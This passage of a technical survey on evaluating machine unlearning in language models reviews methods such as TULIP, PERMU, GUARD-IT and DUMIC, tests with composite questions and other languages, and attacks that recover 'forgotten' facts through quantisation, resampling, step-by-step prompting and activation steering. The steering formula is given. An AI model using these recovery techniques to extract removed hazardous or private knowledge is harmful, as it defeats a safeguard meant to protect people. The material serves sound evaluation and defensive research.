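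Singh and colleagues also built a dataset of 100 facts for models to forget, about little-known historical topics such as the Cod Wars. They included five rewordings of each question in the forget set and used different ones for testing. JensUn scored 0%, NPO 6% and SimNPO 32%, compared with 76% for the original model. The tests used only English questions without follow-ups, so even the 0% score doesn't show whether the facts stay forgotten in a conversation or when the questions are translated.

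### Aiming the loss at the words that carry the fact

In "Mirela Kostrand's father was a beekeeper", only the last word carries the fact that the model should forget. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) presents ATWU, a method that tries to find such words automatically by learning a weight for each token in the forget set. The weight is high if the model can forget the token without getting worse on the retain set, which is more likely for "beekeeper" than for "was".

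ATWU was evaluated with Singh and colleagues' protocol, which uses reworded questions and a judge. On twenty forgotten TOFU authors, with Llama-3.1-8B, ATWU reduced the worst-case score by 95%, compared with 48% for NPO and 69% for SimNPO. JensUn reduced the score by 98%, but a judge preferred its general replies to the original model's only 11% of the time. RMU achieved an 87% reduction after careful tuning, which suggests that some earlier comparisons used poorly tuned versions.

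On a smaller model, the choice of test changed how two unlearning methods compared. FUNDIAL, which concentrates on nouns, scored 0.712 on a surface measure of forgetting and retention that takes little compute, almost the same as ATWU's 0.717. Under the worst-case test, FUNDIAL reduced the forget-set score by 41% and ATWU reduced it by 84%.

The loss function matters as well as the choice of tokens. When Yüce and colleagues used labels that marked the important tokens correctly, plain gradient ascent reduced the worst-case score by only 47%. With the same labels, a loss that stops lowering a token's probability once the token is improbable reduced it by 90%. These are single runs, but the gap is large. It suggests that the problem with fixed wordings lies partly in how strongly training suppresses words, as well as in which words it suppresses.

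### Methods that change the activations

Another approach is to change the activations that lead to the answer, since many wordings may produce similar ones. Kim and colleagues tested this idea by copying a single activation vector from a model that had learned about ten TOFU authors into a reference model that hadn't. On its own, the reference model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly. With a vector copied from a suitable layer, it predicted all of them. The activations at that layer therefore already determined the token, and the later layers only had to decode it.

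The layer varied from one input to another. TULIP, the paper's unlearning method, estimates the layer separately for each answer token and trains the activations at that layer to stop pointing towards the token. The model should then also fail to answer a reworded question that leads to the same token. The table gives forget quality (TOFU's p-value, where higher is better) for Llama-3.1-8B with ten forgotten authors.

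| Method | Original questions | Reworded questions | After 4-bit quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| LUNAR | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| SimNPO | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

TULIP held up well against rewording, while NPO's and SimNPO's scores dropped sharply. But SimNPO had already failed with the original questions, and NPO's scores varied so much over three runs (a standard deviation of 0.17 with the original wording) that the size of its drop is uncertain. The test uses only the one rewording per question that TOFU supplies, so it is much easier to pass than Singh and colleagues' worst-case test. TULIP lost far more from quantisation than from rewording, another sign that a method's robustness to new inputs can differ from its robustness to weight changes.

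LUNAR, the next best method on reworded questions, moves the activations for forgotten questions towards those for questions the model declines to answer. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested it with GPT-4 rewordings of questions about invented contracts. Across three models, the word overlap between their answers and the right ones was at most 0.036. This is strong evidence that the models didn't output the facts, but not that the facts were gone from the weights.

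PERMU acts earlier, on the name in the question. It adds random noise to the representation of "Mirela Kostrand", so that the model can no longer retrieve facts about her, and trains the model to give the same answers without the noise. Most rewordings keep the name, which may explain why PERMU did better than the other methods. With two forgotten authors, the PERMU-trained model gave the right answers to reworded questions a probability of 14.8%, about the same as the reference model's 15.5%. With twenty, the probability was 38.0% for the PERMU-trained model and 12.1% for the reference model.

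GUARD-IT, described by Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A separate program compares each incoming question with the topics the model is meant to forget and redirects the model's activations if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Turani and colleagues report that rewording doesn't affect this check. They also acknowledge that the content stays in the weights, so the method only suits developers who keep the model on their own servers. Anyone testing it should look for questions that fall just below the threshold, and a paraphrase chain could help find them.

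### Whether better training data would solve the problem

These failures may start when the model first learns the facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, using either one description of each fact or several rewordings. They then made the models unlearn some of the facts and tested them with descriptions the models had not seen. By their count, learning from several wordings gave results at least as good as learning from one in 44 of 48 comparisons.

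The improvement was usually small. One measure adjusts for how well each model knew the facts before unlearning. A score of 0.5 means the model loses the facts it should forget and the facts it should keep at the same rate, and higher is better. Learning from several wordings raised this score by only about 0.03 on average across the 24 comparisons that use it. It also made the facts easier to extract before any unlearning. For Llama-2-7B, the average probability of the right completion in unseen wordings rose from 0.47 to 0.68.

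How the training text grouped facts also mattered. When Wu and colleagues put several facts about a person into one paragraph and then tried to remove only some of them, the models often lost the others almost as fast. Writing each fact as a separate sentence reduced this loss, but most text about real people groups facts together, as the paragraphs did.

A developer rarely controls any of this. Pretraining text comes largely from other people's writing, and a private person may appear in it only once. Deletion requests often arrive after the model is in use. Wu and colleagues point out that one celebrity may object to family details that another is happy to leave in. A company that adapts someone else's model can't change the pretraining. The experiments also cover only facts learned in fine-tuning, so the benefit for pretraining is still a conjecture.

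The developer does control the wording of the forget set. In the same experiments, unlearning with several new rewordings instead of one raised the adjusted score on average by about 0.01 for gradient ascent and about 0.05 for task vectors, a method that trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. A developer who trains on several rewordings has to hold out others for testing, preferably written by a different generator. Otherwise the test will only measure how well the model has forgotten a longer list of sentences.

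## Testing with questions that combine facts

The answer to a reworded question about Mirela Kostrand's father is still "beekeeper", but a composite question, which requires two or more facts, can have a different answer. To answer "What food did Mirela Kostrand's father produce for a living?", a model has to connect her father to beekeeping and beekeeping to honey, but it never has to write "beekeeper", the word that unlearning made improbable. It might therefore fail the direct question and still answer "honey". *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can no longer state Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is in.

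A correct answer doesn't prove that the forgotten fact is still in the weights, because the model may have worked it out from facts that the developer wanted it to keep.

### Stored facts and deducible facts

Suppose unlearning only suppressed the fact that Kostrand's father was a beekeeper. The fact is still stored in the weights, and the composite question makes the model use it to reach the answer "honey".

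Now suppose that unlearning removed the fact completely, but the retain set still says that another author, Nils Kostrand, is Mirela's brother and that his father was a beekeeper. The model can combine these facts to deduce that Mirela's father kept bees, and again answer "honey".

If the fact is still stored, unlearning has failed and a better method might succeed, but if the model can only deduce the fact, unlearning may have worked perfectly. The reference model helps tell these cases apart because it has learned about Nils but has never seen the forget set, so it can deduce the answer but can't recall it.

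### Why training can't remove a deducible fact

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set a stricter goal than forgetting the target fact. Let $K$ be the facts a model knew before unlearning and $U$ the facts it lost. The deductive closure $\Omega(K \setminus U)$ contains every remaining fact and everything that follows from those facts under a set of logical rules. The model has deeply unlearned a target fact $k$ if

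$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U)$$

If $U$ contains only the facts in Mirela's biography, both facts about Nils remain, so $k$ is still in the closure no matter how thoroughly training removed $k$ itself.

No training method can avoid this while preserving the retain set and the ability to reason. The retain loss trains the model to keep the facts about who Nils's sister is and what his father did, and a generally capable model can combine two facts. The reference model can do the same, and unlearning is supposed to reproduce its behaviour. Weight-level robustness doesn't help, because the deduction uses knowledge that the retain loss protected, so nobody has to restore what was removed.

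A developer could train the model to refuse the final question. But a user could still ask who Mirela's brother is, then ask what his father did, and draw the conclusion themselves.

A model may know both facts but fail to combine them. Many everyday inferences are also only probable. For example, if Nils is Mirela's half-brother, they may have different fathers. One of Wu and colleagues' rules treats anyone whose father is a woman's husband as her child, which is wrong for stepchildren.

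### Deleting more facts or claiming less

One response is to delete some of the supporting facts too. Deleting either Mirela's relationship to Nils or his father's occupation is enough to block the deduction about her. Wu and colleagues call a set of deletions minimal if it makes the target impossible to deduce and every deletion in it is necessary. There can be several minimal sets, and the choice between them determines whose information is lost.

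They measured how many other facts a model loses when it forgets one, using 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules connecting the facts. Recall is the largest share of any minimal set that the model lost. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that it kept. Across four methods and four models, no combination reached 0.8 on both measures, even though the aim was to forget only one fact at a time. The closest was gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, which had an accuracy of 0.77 once recall reached 0.8, so the model lost about 160 of the roughly 700 facts in order to forget one.

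Even a recall of 0.8 leaves the target deducible, because if the lost facts blocked every deduction, they would include a complete minimal set and recall would be 1. But Wu and colleagues asked only direct questions about each fact, so their results show what someone could deduce from the model's answers, not whether the model would make the deduction itself.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes DUMIC, a more recent method that chooses deletions more carefully. It searches a model for chains of facts that support the target, then deletes the target and a set of facts that breaks every chain it found. Of the sets that would do this, it picks the one whose facts the model is least confident in overall.

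Suppose there is a second chain through Mirela's mother, Ingrid:

| Chain | First fact | Second fact |
|---|---|---|
| Through Nils | Nils is Mirela's brother (0.9) | Nils's father was a beekeeper (0.6) |
| Through Ingrid | Ingrid is Mirela's mother (0.8) | Ingrid's husband was a beekeeper (0.7) |

The method deletes the two facts on the right because this option has the lowest total confidence, 1.3, compared with 3.0 for deleting all four. This removes part of Nils's biography from the model because of his sister's request. The method can't take his interests into account, because confidence measures only how firmly the model holds a fact.

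Wang, Niu and colleagues tried three forget sets for 100 facts about Harry Potter. The table gives their results with NPO. "Support broken" is the average reduction in the model's confidence in the supporting chains. A chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong. "Nearby answers unchanged" covers related facts outside the chains. The reasoning score comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Before unlearning, it was 0.900 for Qwen and 0.814 for Gemma.

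| Model | Facts deleted | Support broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.882 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all support found | 0.965 | 0.647 | 0.878 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.568 | 0.897 | 0.746 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.712 |
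| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all support found | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The minimum cut is clearly better than deleting everything, but it doesn't make the targets impossible to deduce. The support score is an average over chains, so a fact can score 0.9 while one of its ten chains remains intact, and one chain is enough to deduce it. The search also misses some chains. Protection weakened as the number of targets grew, with the average score on Qwen falling from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. The targets were the facts with the most supporting chains, so less connected facts may be easier to protect.

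In the last row, Gemma's reasoning score fell to zero, but its MMLU score fell only from 0.760 to 0.732. A model in that state would pass any unlearning test made of composite questions, because it can no longer reason. Anyone running such a test therefore needs a separate measure of reasoning.

Instead of deleting more facts, a developer can claim only that the unlearned model reveals no more about Mirela's father than a model that never saw her biography, and acknowledge that the fact can still be deduced from what is known about Nils. For privacy requests this seems the better default, since the remaining information also belongs to Nils, who may want the model to keep it. This weaker claim isn't enough for hazardous knowledge, as Shumailov and colleagues' bomb example showed. Deleting the supporting facts matters most in that case, but it would also lose the most useful knowledge, because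 those facts may be ordinary chemistry or biology.

### Evidence from one-step inferences

Most experiments with composite questions test whether a model still uses a fact it was meant to forget. Wang and colleagues, whose paraphrase results appear in the previous section, tested Llama-2-7B with what they call one-hop questions, which go one step beyond a forgotten fact. For example, if the model has to forget that Prince William is Prince Charles's son, they ask it for the birthday of Prince Charles's son.

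The answers of models unlearned by gradient ascent and NPO had a 99% word overlap with the correct answers. PERMU lowered the overlap to 86%. Instructing the original model to behave as if it had forgotten the subject lowered it further, to 82%, but made its other answers somewhat worse. The reference model's overlap was 49%.

These results show that the models had not forgotten. They don't show that composite questions detected knowledge that direct questions would have missed, because the one-hop table doesn't include scores for the direct questions. In the same paper's Harry Potter experiment, the overlap was still above 90% for gradient ascent and NPO on the original questions, so unlearning may have been weak throughout.

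The reference model is also imperfect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it without the forget set, but Llama 2's pretraining data presumably already covered the British royal family. Its scores on two of their other tests, with reversed questions and with aliases, are identical to two decimal places although the questions differ, which suggests that at least one score is wrong. The example question also has two correct answers, because Prince Charles has two sons.

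Sinha, Baser and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack*, report that 62.5% of the step-by-step prompts they generated retrieved supposedly forgotten Harry Potter facts from one unlearned Llama model. Many of the successful prompts might retrieve the same few facts, so the percentage doesn't show how much of the forget set leaked.

### Six ways of combining facts

Most earlier benchmarks use only chains, in which one fact leads to the next. Leak-Resistant Unlearning, which Qian and colleagues published in August 2026, adds five other structures. The table shows an example of each, written for the Kostrand case, and the percentage of its original accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B lost after unlearning. A low figure means the model still answered most of the questions it could answer before.

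| Structure | Example | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What was the occupation of Mirela Kostrand's father? | 72.0 | 71.9 | 22.0 |
| Chain | What food did Mirela Kostrand's father produce for a living? | 82.8 | 60.6 | 33.0 |
| General rule | What protective clothing did Mirela Kostrand's father need at work? | 76.7 | 63.0 | 6.8 |
| Alias | What did the father of the author of *A Ledger of Salt* do for a living? | 69.1 | 59.9 | 81.6 |
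| Shared property | What job did Mirela Kostrand's father and Edmund Hillary have in common? | 74.7 | 44.3 | 87.9 |
| Elimination | If Mirela Kostrand's father wasn't a carpenter, what was he? | 33.3 | 31.4 | 81.3 |
| Backward reasoning | Everyone who worked with Mirela Kostrand's father kept bees, but Anna didn't. What follows? | 88.6 | 26.8 | 10.6 |

Qian and colleagues built the questions from facts in the Harry Potter books and in MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions based on the public database Wikidata. A program paired facts that fit each structure, and GPT-4o turned each pair into a question without naming what links them. A question asking which continent Louis Joseph was a citizen of, for instance, must not mention France. A second model broke each question back into its steps, and the researchers discarded questions whose steps didn't match the original facts. They also removed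 questions with more than one right answer.

After NPO, Llama lost 61% of its accuracy on chains but only 27% on backward reasoning and 31% on elimination. Testing only direct questions and chains would have made the forgetting look much more complete than it was. The structure with the largest loss varied with the unlearning method and the model. RMU showed almost the opposite pattern on Llama, which lost 81% of its accuracy on elimination questions, but Qwen3-14B lost only 14% on them after RMU.

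Some of these differences probably have little to do with forgotten knowledge. One published example of backward reasoning states that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person won't. The model has to conclude that this person isn't Dumbledore's student, which requires logic but no knowledge of the books. Elimination questions rule out a wrong answer, as a tester does by rejecting "carpenter" in a conversation. A reference model would show how many questions need the forgotten facts, but Qian and colleagues compared each model only with its original. Human reviewers rated the questions highly, but they checked whether each question broke down into the intended facts, not whether someone could answer it without those facts.

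After unlearning with a method called attention shifting, Llama's accuracy on general-rule questions rose by 55%. Unlearning can't have taught the model the facts, so the score must also reflect other changes, such as how the model handles that type of question.

### Is a composite question easier to recover?

Qian and colleagues also tried to restore answers that the unlearned models no longer gave. They sampled five replies instead of taking the most probable one, repeated important words from the question, or rounded the weights to 4 bits. They report that answers to composite questions were often easier to recover than answers to direct ones.

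Their table covers six unlearning methods, three models and three recovery methods, which makes 54 comparisons. The recovery rate was higher for composite questions in 40 of them, lower in 12 and the same in two. For Llama unlearned by gradient ascent, sampling recovered 56.3% of composite questions and 42.4% of direct ones. The median difference was much smaller, at about 3 percentage points. For Llama unlearned by attention shifting, all three methods recovered a higher share of direct questions than of composite ones.

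Qian and colleagues think that unlearning suppresses the most direct route to a fact and leaves deeper connections intact. This is plausible, but the answers to composite questions may also be easier to guess. There are far fewer continents than countries, so a model that has truly forgotten Louis Joseph's citizenship still has a good chance of saying "Europe" at least once in five attempts. Without a reference model, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from guessing.

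### Separating storage from deduction

To tell the two leaks apart, the tester first maps the facts linked to the target. For Kostrand's father, these include facts that support the target, such as his son's biography, and facts that follow from it, such as what beekeepers produce. The tester then marks each fact as part of the forget set, part of the retain set or general knowledge.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, automate much of this for real knowledge. They use Wikidata to find candidate facts and ask the unlearned model whether each is true, with "unknown" as a third option. They keep those it affirms with a probability of at least about 50%, then use a stronger language model to judge whether the target fact follows from them. In their example, a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still affirm that it has a summit crater and that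 volcanic activity forms craters. They found that ordinary tests overestimate forgetting, and that even facts the model was unsure of could help an adversary infer the target.

The judge also needs a control. It learned in training that Mount Fuji is a volcano, so it may accept weak evidence for this, such as the presence of a crater, which a meteorite could also have made. Wei and colleagues checked their judge against human experts, but the experts also know that Mount Fuji is a volcano and may have the same bias. Replacing the real names with invented ones would make the judge rely on the evidence.

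The next step is to write questions of two and three steps. The instructions for generating questions in *GONE* (2026), a benchmark based on networks of linked facts, limit them to 25 words for two steps and 28 for three, and forbid any mention of the answer. The target should come at the end of some questions and in the middle of others:

- Two steps, target last: What did the father of the author of *A Ledger of Salt* do for a living?
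- Two steps, target in the middle: What food did Mirela Kostrand's father produce for a living?
- Three steps: What food did the father of the author of *A Ledger of Salt* produce for a living?

Questions with only a few plausible answers, such as continents, are best avoided.

The tester then asks the original model every step separately, followed by the whole question. If the original doesn't know who wrote *A Ledger of Salt*, or knows each fact but can't combine them, its failure after unlearning means nothing and the question should go. The unlearned model should also answer the steps it was meant to keep, such as what beekeepers produce. For the remaining questions, the results of the unlearned and reference models suggest different explanations:

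| Unlearned model | Reference model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The fact is still stored |
| Right | Right | The fact is deducible, or the answer is easy to guess |
| Wrong | Right | Unlearning damaged retained facts or reasoning |
| Wrong | Wrong | This question found no leak |

One question is weak evidence, so the tester should compare totals. For example, the original model might answer 60 composite questions correctly, the unlearned model 20 of those and the reference model 5. Deduction and guessing would then probably account for about 5 of the unlearned model's 20 correct answers, and most of the other 15 would suggest that it still stores the facts.

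When the reference model answers correctly, the unlearned model may still remember the fact even though it could also have deduced it. If the tester controls the training data, as in TOFU, a second reference model can settle the matter. The tester trains it without Mirela's biography or the two facts about Nils, then applies the same unlearning method to a model that was trained on Mirela's biography but not on those two facts. If this unlearned model still answers "honey" and the new reference model doesn't, the unlearned model can't have deduced the answer from Nils's biography.

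For real knowledge there is usually no reference model, but the map still allows a rougher check. The tester asks the unlearned model for each supporting fact. If every known chain includes a fact the model can't supply, but the model still answers the composite question, storage is the more likely explanation. However, the model may know a chain that the map leaves out.

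## Testing in other languages

A translated question asks for the same fact as the original, but in words that an English forget set probably does not contain. Whether forgetting in English extends to another language depends on how much of the model's internal computation for answering the question is shared between the two languages.

### Where two languages meet inside a model

Xiang and colleagues draw on earlier research that divides the layers of a multilingual model into three rough stages. The early layers process words in a particular language. The middle layers represent meaning in much the same form for every language, though this form is often closest to that of the language that dominated the training text, usually English. The late layers turn this meaning into words in the language of the answer.

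If that is right, "What was the occupation of Mirela Kostrand's father?" and "Was war der Vater von Mirela Kostrand von Beruf?" lead to nearly the same representation in the middle of the model. The late layers then produce "beekeeper" or *Imker*. Unlearning in English could interrupt this route at any stage. To find out which, a tester can choose the languages of the question and the answer separately, for instance by adding "Answer in German" to an English question. The three-stage account predicts a different pattern of leaks for each stage:

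| What English unlearning disrupts | English question, English answer | English question, German answer | German question, English answer | German question, German answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading English | Blocked | Blocked | Leaks | Leaks |
| The shared middle | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Writing English | Blocked | Leaks | Blocked | Leaks |

A tester who translates the whole test into German gets only the results in the last column, which look the same in the first and third rows. Real models use the same layers for every language, so their results will rarely match a row exactly.

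### Learning, unlearning and asking in different languages

Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU into four languages, chosen to separate the effect of script from that of language family. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on TOFU's invented authors in one language, unlearned two of them in one language, and asked about those two in all five languages. A separate model judged whether each answer and the correct one implied each other, giving a score from 0 to 100.

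The table shows the scores for questions asked in the language in which the model had learned the facts. The scores after unlearning are calculated from the reported changes, which are averages over five pairs of forgotten authors.

| Learned in | Before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 86 | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 | 84 | 84 | 88 |
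| German | 90 | 49 | 87 | 4 | 80 | 82 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 89 | 84 | 5 | 92 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 82 | 70 | 83 | 4 |

Unlearning worked almost completely when it was done in the language in which the model had learned the facts, and much less well otherwise. Unlearning in English had the largest effect on facts learned in other languages. It lowered the score for facts learned in Turkish from 99 to 44 and for facts learned in German from 90 to 49, but it had no effect on facts learned in Chinese.

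The Turkish result is surprising because the model could hardly answer in English even before unlearning, when it scored only 11 on English questions about the Turkish-taught authors. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an English question still reached the right representation in the middle of the model, but the model then failed to express the answer in English. Training on English questions could therefore interfere with the route to the Turkish answer.

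They tested this explanation by telling the models, before any unlearning, to answer in the language in which they had learned the facts. On German questions about facts learned in English, the models scored 11 when they answered in German and 72 when they had to answer in English. Scores rose for every combination of two languages, by between 5 and 61 points. The gains correlated with how far forgetting carried over between the same two languages (r = 0.50). The correlation is moderate and based on 20 combinations, but it fits the idea of a shared middle.

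### Low scores before unlearning

The German score of 11 also shows how a language test can mislead. Facts that Qwen had learned only in English scored 10 to 15 in the other four languages before unlearning, and 4 to 10 after unlearning in English. A tester who saw only the later scores would conclude that the forgetting had spread to every language, when the model could hardly answer in those other languages even before unlearning.

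This is a floor problem, meaning the score starts so close to its minimum that it can't fall far. Low scores in another language are evidence of forgetting only if the original model scored much higher in that language.

One solution is to teach the facts in every language first. Xiang and colleagues did this with Qwen and Gemma2-9B and then unlearned in English only:

| Model | English | Turkish | German | Russian | Chinese |
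|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 95 | 92 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen, after | 7 | 43 | 50 | 78 | 92 |
| Gemma, before | 92 | 82 | 97 | 97 | 90 |
| Gemma, after | 0 | 6 | 27 | 58 | 79 |

After accounting for the floor, both models appear to have forgotten the authors when asked in English, but asking in Chinese recovers most of the facts. The languages rank in the same order for both models, although Gemma forgot more and its figures come from a single run.

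Teaching a fact separately in five languages may exaggerate the problem, however, because the model may store each version partly separately. Most private people appear in training text in only one or two languages. Gemma is a more realistic case because it could answer in German, with a score of 86, about authors it had learned about only in English. Unlearning in English reduced that score to 13 and the Russian score from 47 to 7, so most of the forgetting carried over to languages in which the model had not been taught the facts.

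Languages with a low starting score are still worth testing. They can't support a claim of forgetting, but they can reveal a leak, because unlearning can raise their scores. In one run, Gemma learned about the authors in Turkish and then unlearned them in Turkish by gradient ascent. Its Turkish score fell from 91 to 22, but its Russian score rose from 15 to 44. The rise may be partly chance, since there were only 40 questions, and the judging model may have given credit to damaged text.

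### Which layers unlearning changes

To find where in a model unlearning acts, Xiang and colleagues gave a model the same question in two languages and compared its activations at the last word of the input, layer by layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. In the fine-tuned model, the similarity stayed high through the middle layers and dropped sharply in the late ones, where the model prepares to write in different languages. The drop was much smaller when they told the model to answer both versions in English.

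Unlearning changed this pattern only in the late layers, as suppression would. Consistent with this, each question's activations were nearly the same before and after unlearning through about the first two thirds of the layers, though they changed somewhat more for Chinese.

The measure is coarse, though. Even unrelated questions have fairly similar activations, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that high similarity doesn't prove that the model is retrieving a fact. A small change in one part of the activations could remove a fact while barely changing the overall similarity.

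They also found that the activations for forgotten authors didn't return to those of the model before it was trained on any TOFU authors. This is weaker evidence of suppression than it may seem, because the unlearned model still retained information about 198 other authors and so should differ from a model trained on none. A reference model trained on those 198 is the better comparison.

Stronger evidence comes from the steering experiment, which recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma by reversing the change in activations while the model was running. To avoid putting the forgotten facts into the model by accident, Xiang and colleagues chose other authors from the retain set and unlearned them in a separate copy. They compared the activations of this copy with those of the fine-tuned model on the same English questions, and averaged the difference at each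 layer to get a direction $g$. While the original unlearned model was answering questions about its own forgotten authors, they changed its activations $h$ at several consecutive layers:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\, \|h\|_2\, g$$

The direction $g$ has length 1, so $\alpha$ sets the size of the push relative to the activations. For English and Chinese questions to Qwen, $\alpha$ was 0.5, a large push. Pushes of the same relative size in random directions recovered much less, so the direction matters.

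The direction came only from English questions, but it also brought back answers in the other languages. A direction computed from Chinese questions worked too. Recovery also didn't depend on the model having been trained to answer "I don't know". When Gemma was unlearned by gradient ascent instead, the best recovery in each language ranged from 42% to 81% across languages, and with NPO it ranged from 51% to 69%.

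Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength using the forgotten questions themselves, so these figures estimate the most that steering could recover, not what a typical attacker would get. For testers, the result mainly explains why a model can seem to forget a fact in English but still state it in another language. Much of the knowledge is still in the weights, and unlearning has blocked some ways of expressing it more than others.

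### Removing what the languages share

If the languages share a representation, removing the shared part should produce forgetting in all of them. Lizzo and Heck tested this with UNLEARN, a method that changes the weights directly. At each layer, it trains a small matrix $T$ to hold the target facts while the rest of the model stays fixed. It then makes a second version, $T'$, without the parts of $T$ that overlap with related tasks, and subtracts a mixture of the two from the layer's weights $W$:

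$$W' = W - \alpha T' - (1-\alpha)T$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly the method protects the related tasks. Lizzo and Heck compared the matrices for different languages and separated a shared component from a remainder specific to each language. Subtracting the shared component caused forgetting in every language, while subtracting one language's remainder mainly affected that language.

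This intervention is more direct evidence for a shared middle than similarities between activations are, because it shows the effect of changing the weights. But damaging a shared component could also make the model worse at answering any question about authors, so researchers need to check in every language that the model still knows the facts it was meant to retain.

Their dataset, cTOFU, contains TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also includes Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. The table shows forget quality for Llama 3 when it has to forget twenty authors. A score above 0.1 counts as a pass. Before unlearning, every score was below $10^{-11}$.

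| Unlearned in | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi, Latin letters | Hindi, native script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.174 | 0.040 |
| Spanish | 0.182 | 0.271 | 0.193 | 0.035 | 0.0001 |
| Italian | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Hindi, native script | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 0.0000009 | 0.090 | 0.154 |

After unlearning in English, the model passed in Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi but failed in native-script Hindi. Someone who tested only the European languages would have missed the failure. Unlearning in native-script Hindi transferred much less, and the model didn't pass even in romanised Hindi.

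The English-to-Hindi failure was narrow, and a p-value doesn't measure how many facts leaked. It also doesn't show whether the unlearned model still prefers the true answers or differs from the reference model because of some other damage. Such damage is possible, because the model's utility in Hindi fell from 0.41 to 0.28. A tester would need to read the model's written answers to find out.

Comparing scripts is more informative because the language and the facts stay the same. Aya 23, a model built for multilingual use, gave the same result after unlearning in English. It scored 0.149 in romanised Hindi but 0.040 in native script, and 0.153 in romanised Chinese but 0.046 in Chinese characters.

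These results come from Lizzo and Heck's own method. In an earlier paper, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), they compared it with several other methods and found that it was the only one to reach the pass mark between any two languages. The others had mostly failed in English as well, so we can learn little about transfer from their failure in Spanish.

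The earlier paper also tried Llama 2 and Mistral, which had little ability in Spanish. In both, forgetting transferred poorly between English and Spanish with every method it tried. Forgetting transferred better in Llama 4 and Magistral than in the older Llama 3 and Mixtral. Both findings suggest that forgetting spreads more easily in models whose languages are better connected, and that old results may underestimate how well it transfers in newer models.

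### Related languages or more training text?

If some property of a language predicted where forgetting would fail, a tester could check only the risky languages. In a 2025 study of how misinformation spreads between languages, Taiming Lu and Philipp Koehn attributed differences in transfer mainly to how much training text each language has. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues argue in *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) that this explanation is incomplete.

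They fine-tuned Aya-Expanse 8B on TOFU in ten languages, then unlearned two authors in one language at a time. Unlike Xiang and colleagues, they also trained a reference model without those authors, and its scores serve as the floor in each language. The table shows the average length-corrected probability of the right answer, as a percentage, after unlearning in English. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss.

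| Question language | Before | Reference model | Gradient difference | With divergence penalty | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| French | 96 | 10 | 24 | 13 | 68 |
| Indonesian | 95 | 8 | 28 | 18 | 75 |
| Korean | 93 | 10 | 30 | 22 | 68 |
| Russian | 90 | 8 | 45 | 35 | 76 |
| Japanese | 91 | 13 | 57 | 50 | 81 |
| Hebrew | 92 | 11 | 61 | 52 | 81 |
| Arabic | 91 | 10 | 63 | 54 | 83 |
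| Farsi | 91 | 10 | 65 | 59 | 86 |
| Hindi | 98 | 31 | 86 | 79 | 96 |

No method reduced knowledge of the targeted facts to the reference model's level in any of the nine other languages, although gradient difference with the divergence penalty came close in French. NPO left the most of this knowledge intact, partly because it also removed less in English, but it better preserved the facts the model was meant to keep. The probability of the English answers for those facts was 96% after NPO and 74% after gradient difference.

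Hindi has the highest scores in every column, including the reference model's, possibly because the model splits Hindi words into many tokens, most of which are easy to predict from the ones before. That would raise the average probability per token even for a fact the model had never learned. Comparing the Hindi and French scores without the reference model would therefore exaggerate the difference between them.

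To test what drives transfer, Farashah and colleagues compared the results for all 90 language pairs with measures of how much the two languages differ. Differences in syntax predicted transfer best, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40, followed by differences in sound inventories, at 0.22 to 0.30.

Syntax only weakly predicts how much a model forgets in another language, since a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation. The model retained most of the facts it was meant to forget when tested in Hindi, which belongs to the same family as English, but lost nearly as many in Korean, which is unrelated to English, as in French.

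The amount of training text doesn't explain the results well either. In the version with the divergence penalty, unlearning in Arabic left the probability of the English answers at 48%, while unlearning in Indonesian left it at 6%. Yet Farashah and colleagues place Arabic in their highest resource class and Indonesian two classes lower. Some of the effect of unlearning in Indonesian was general damage, because it also reduced the probability of retained English answers from 98% to 81%.

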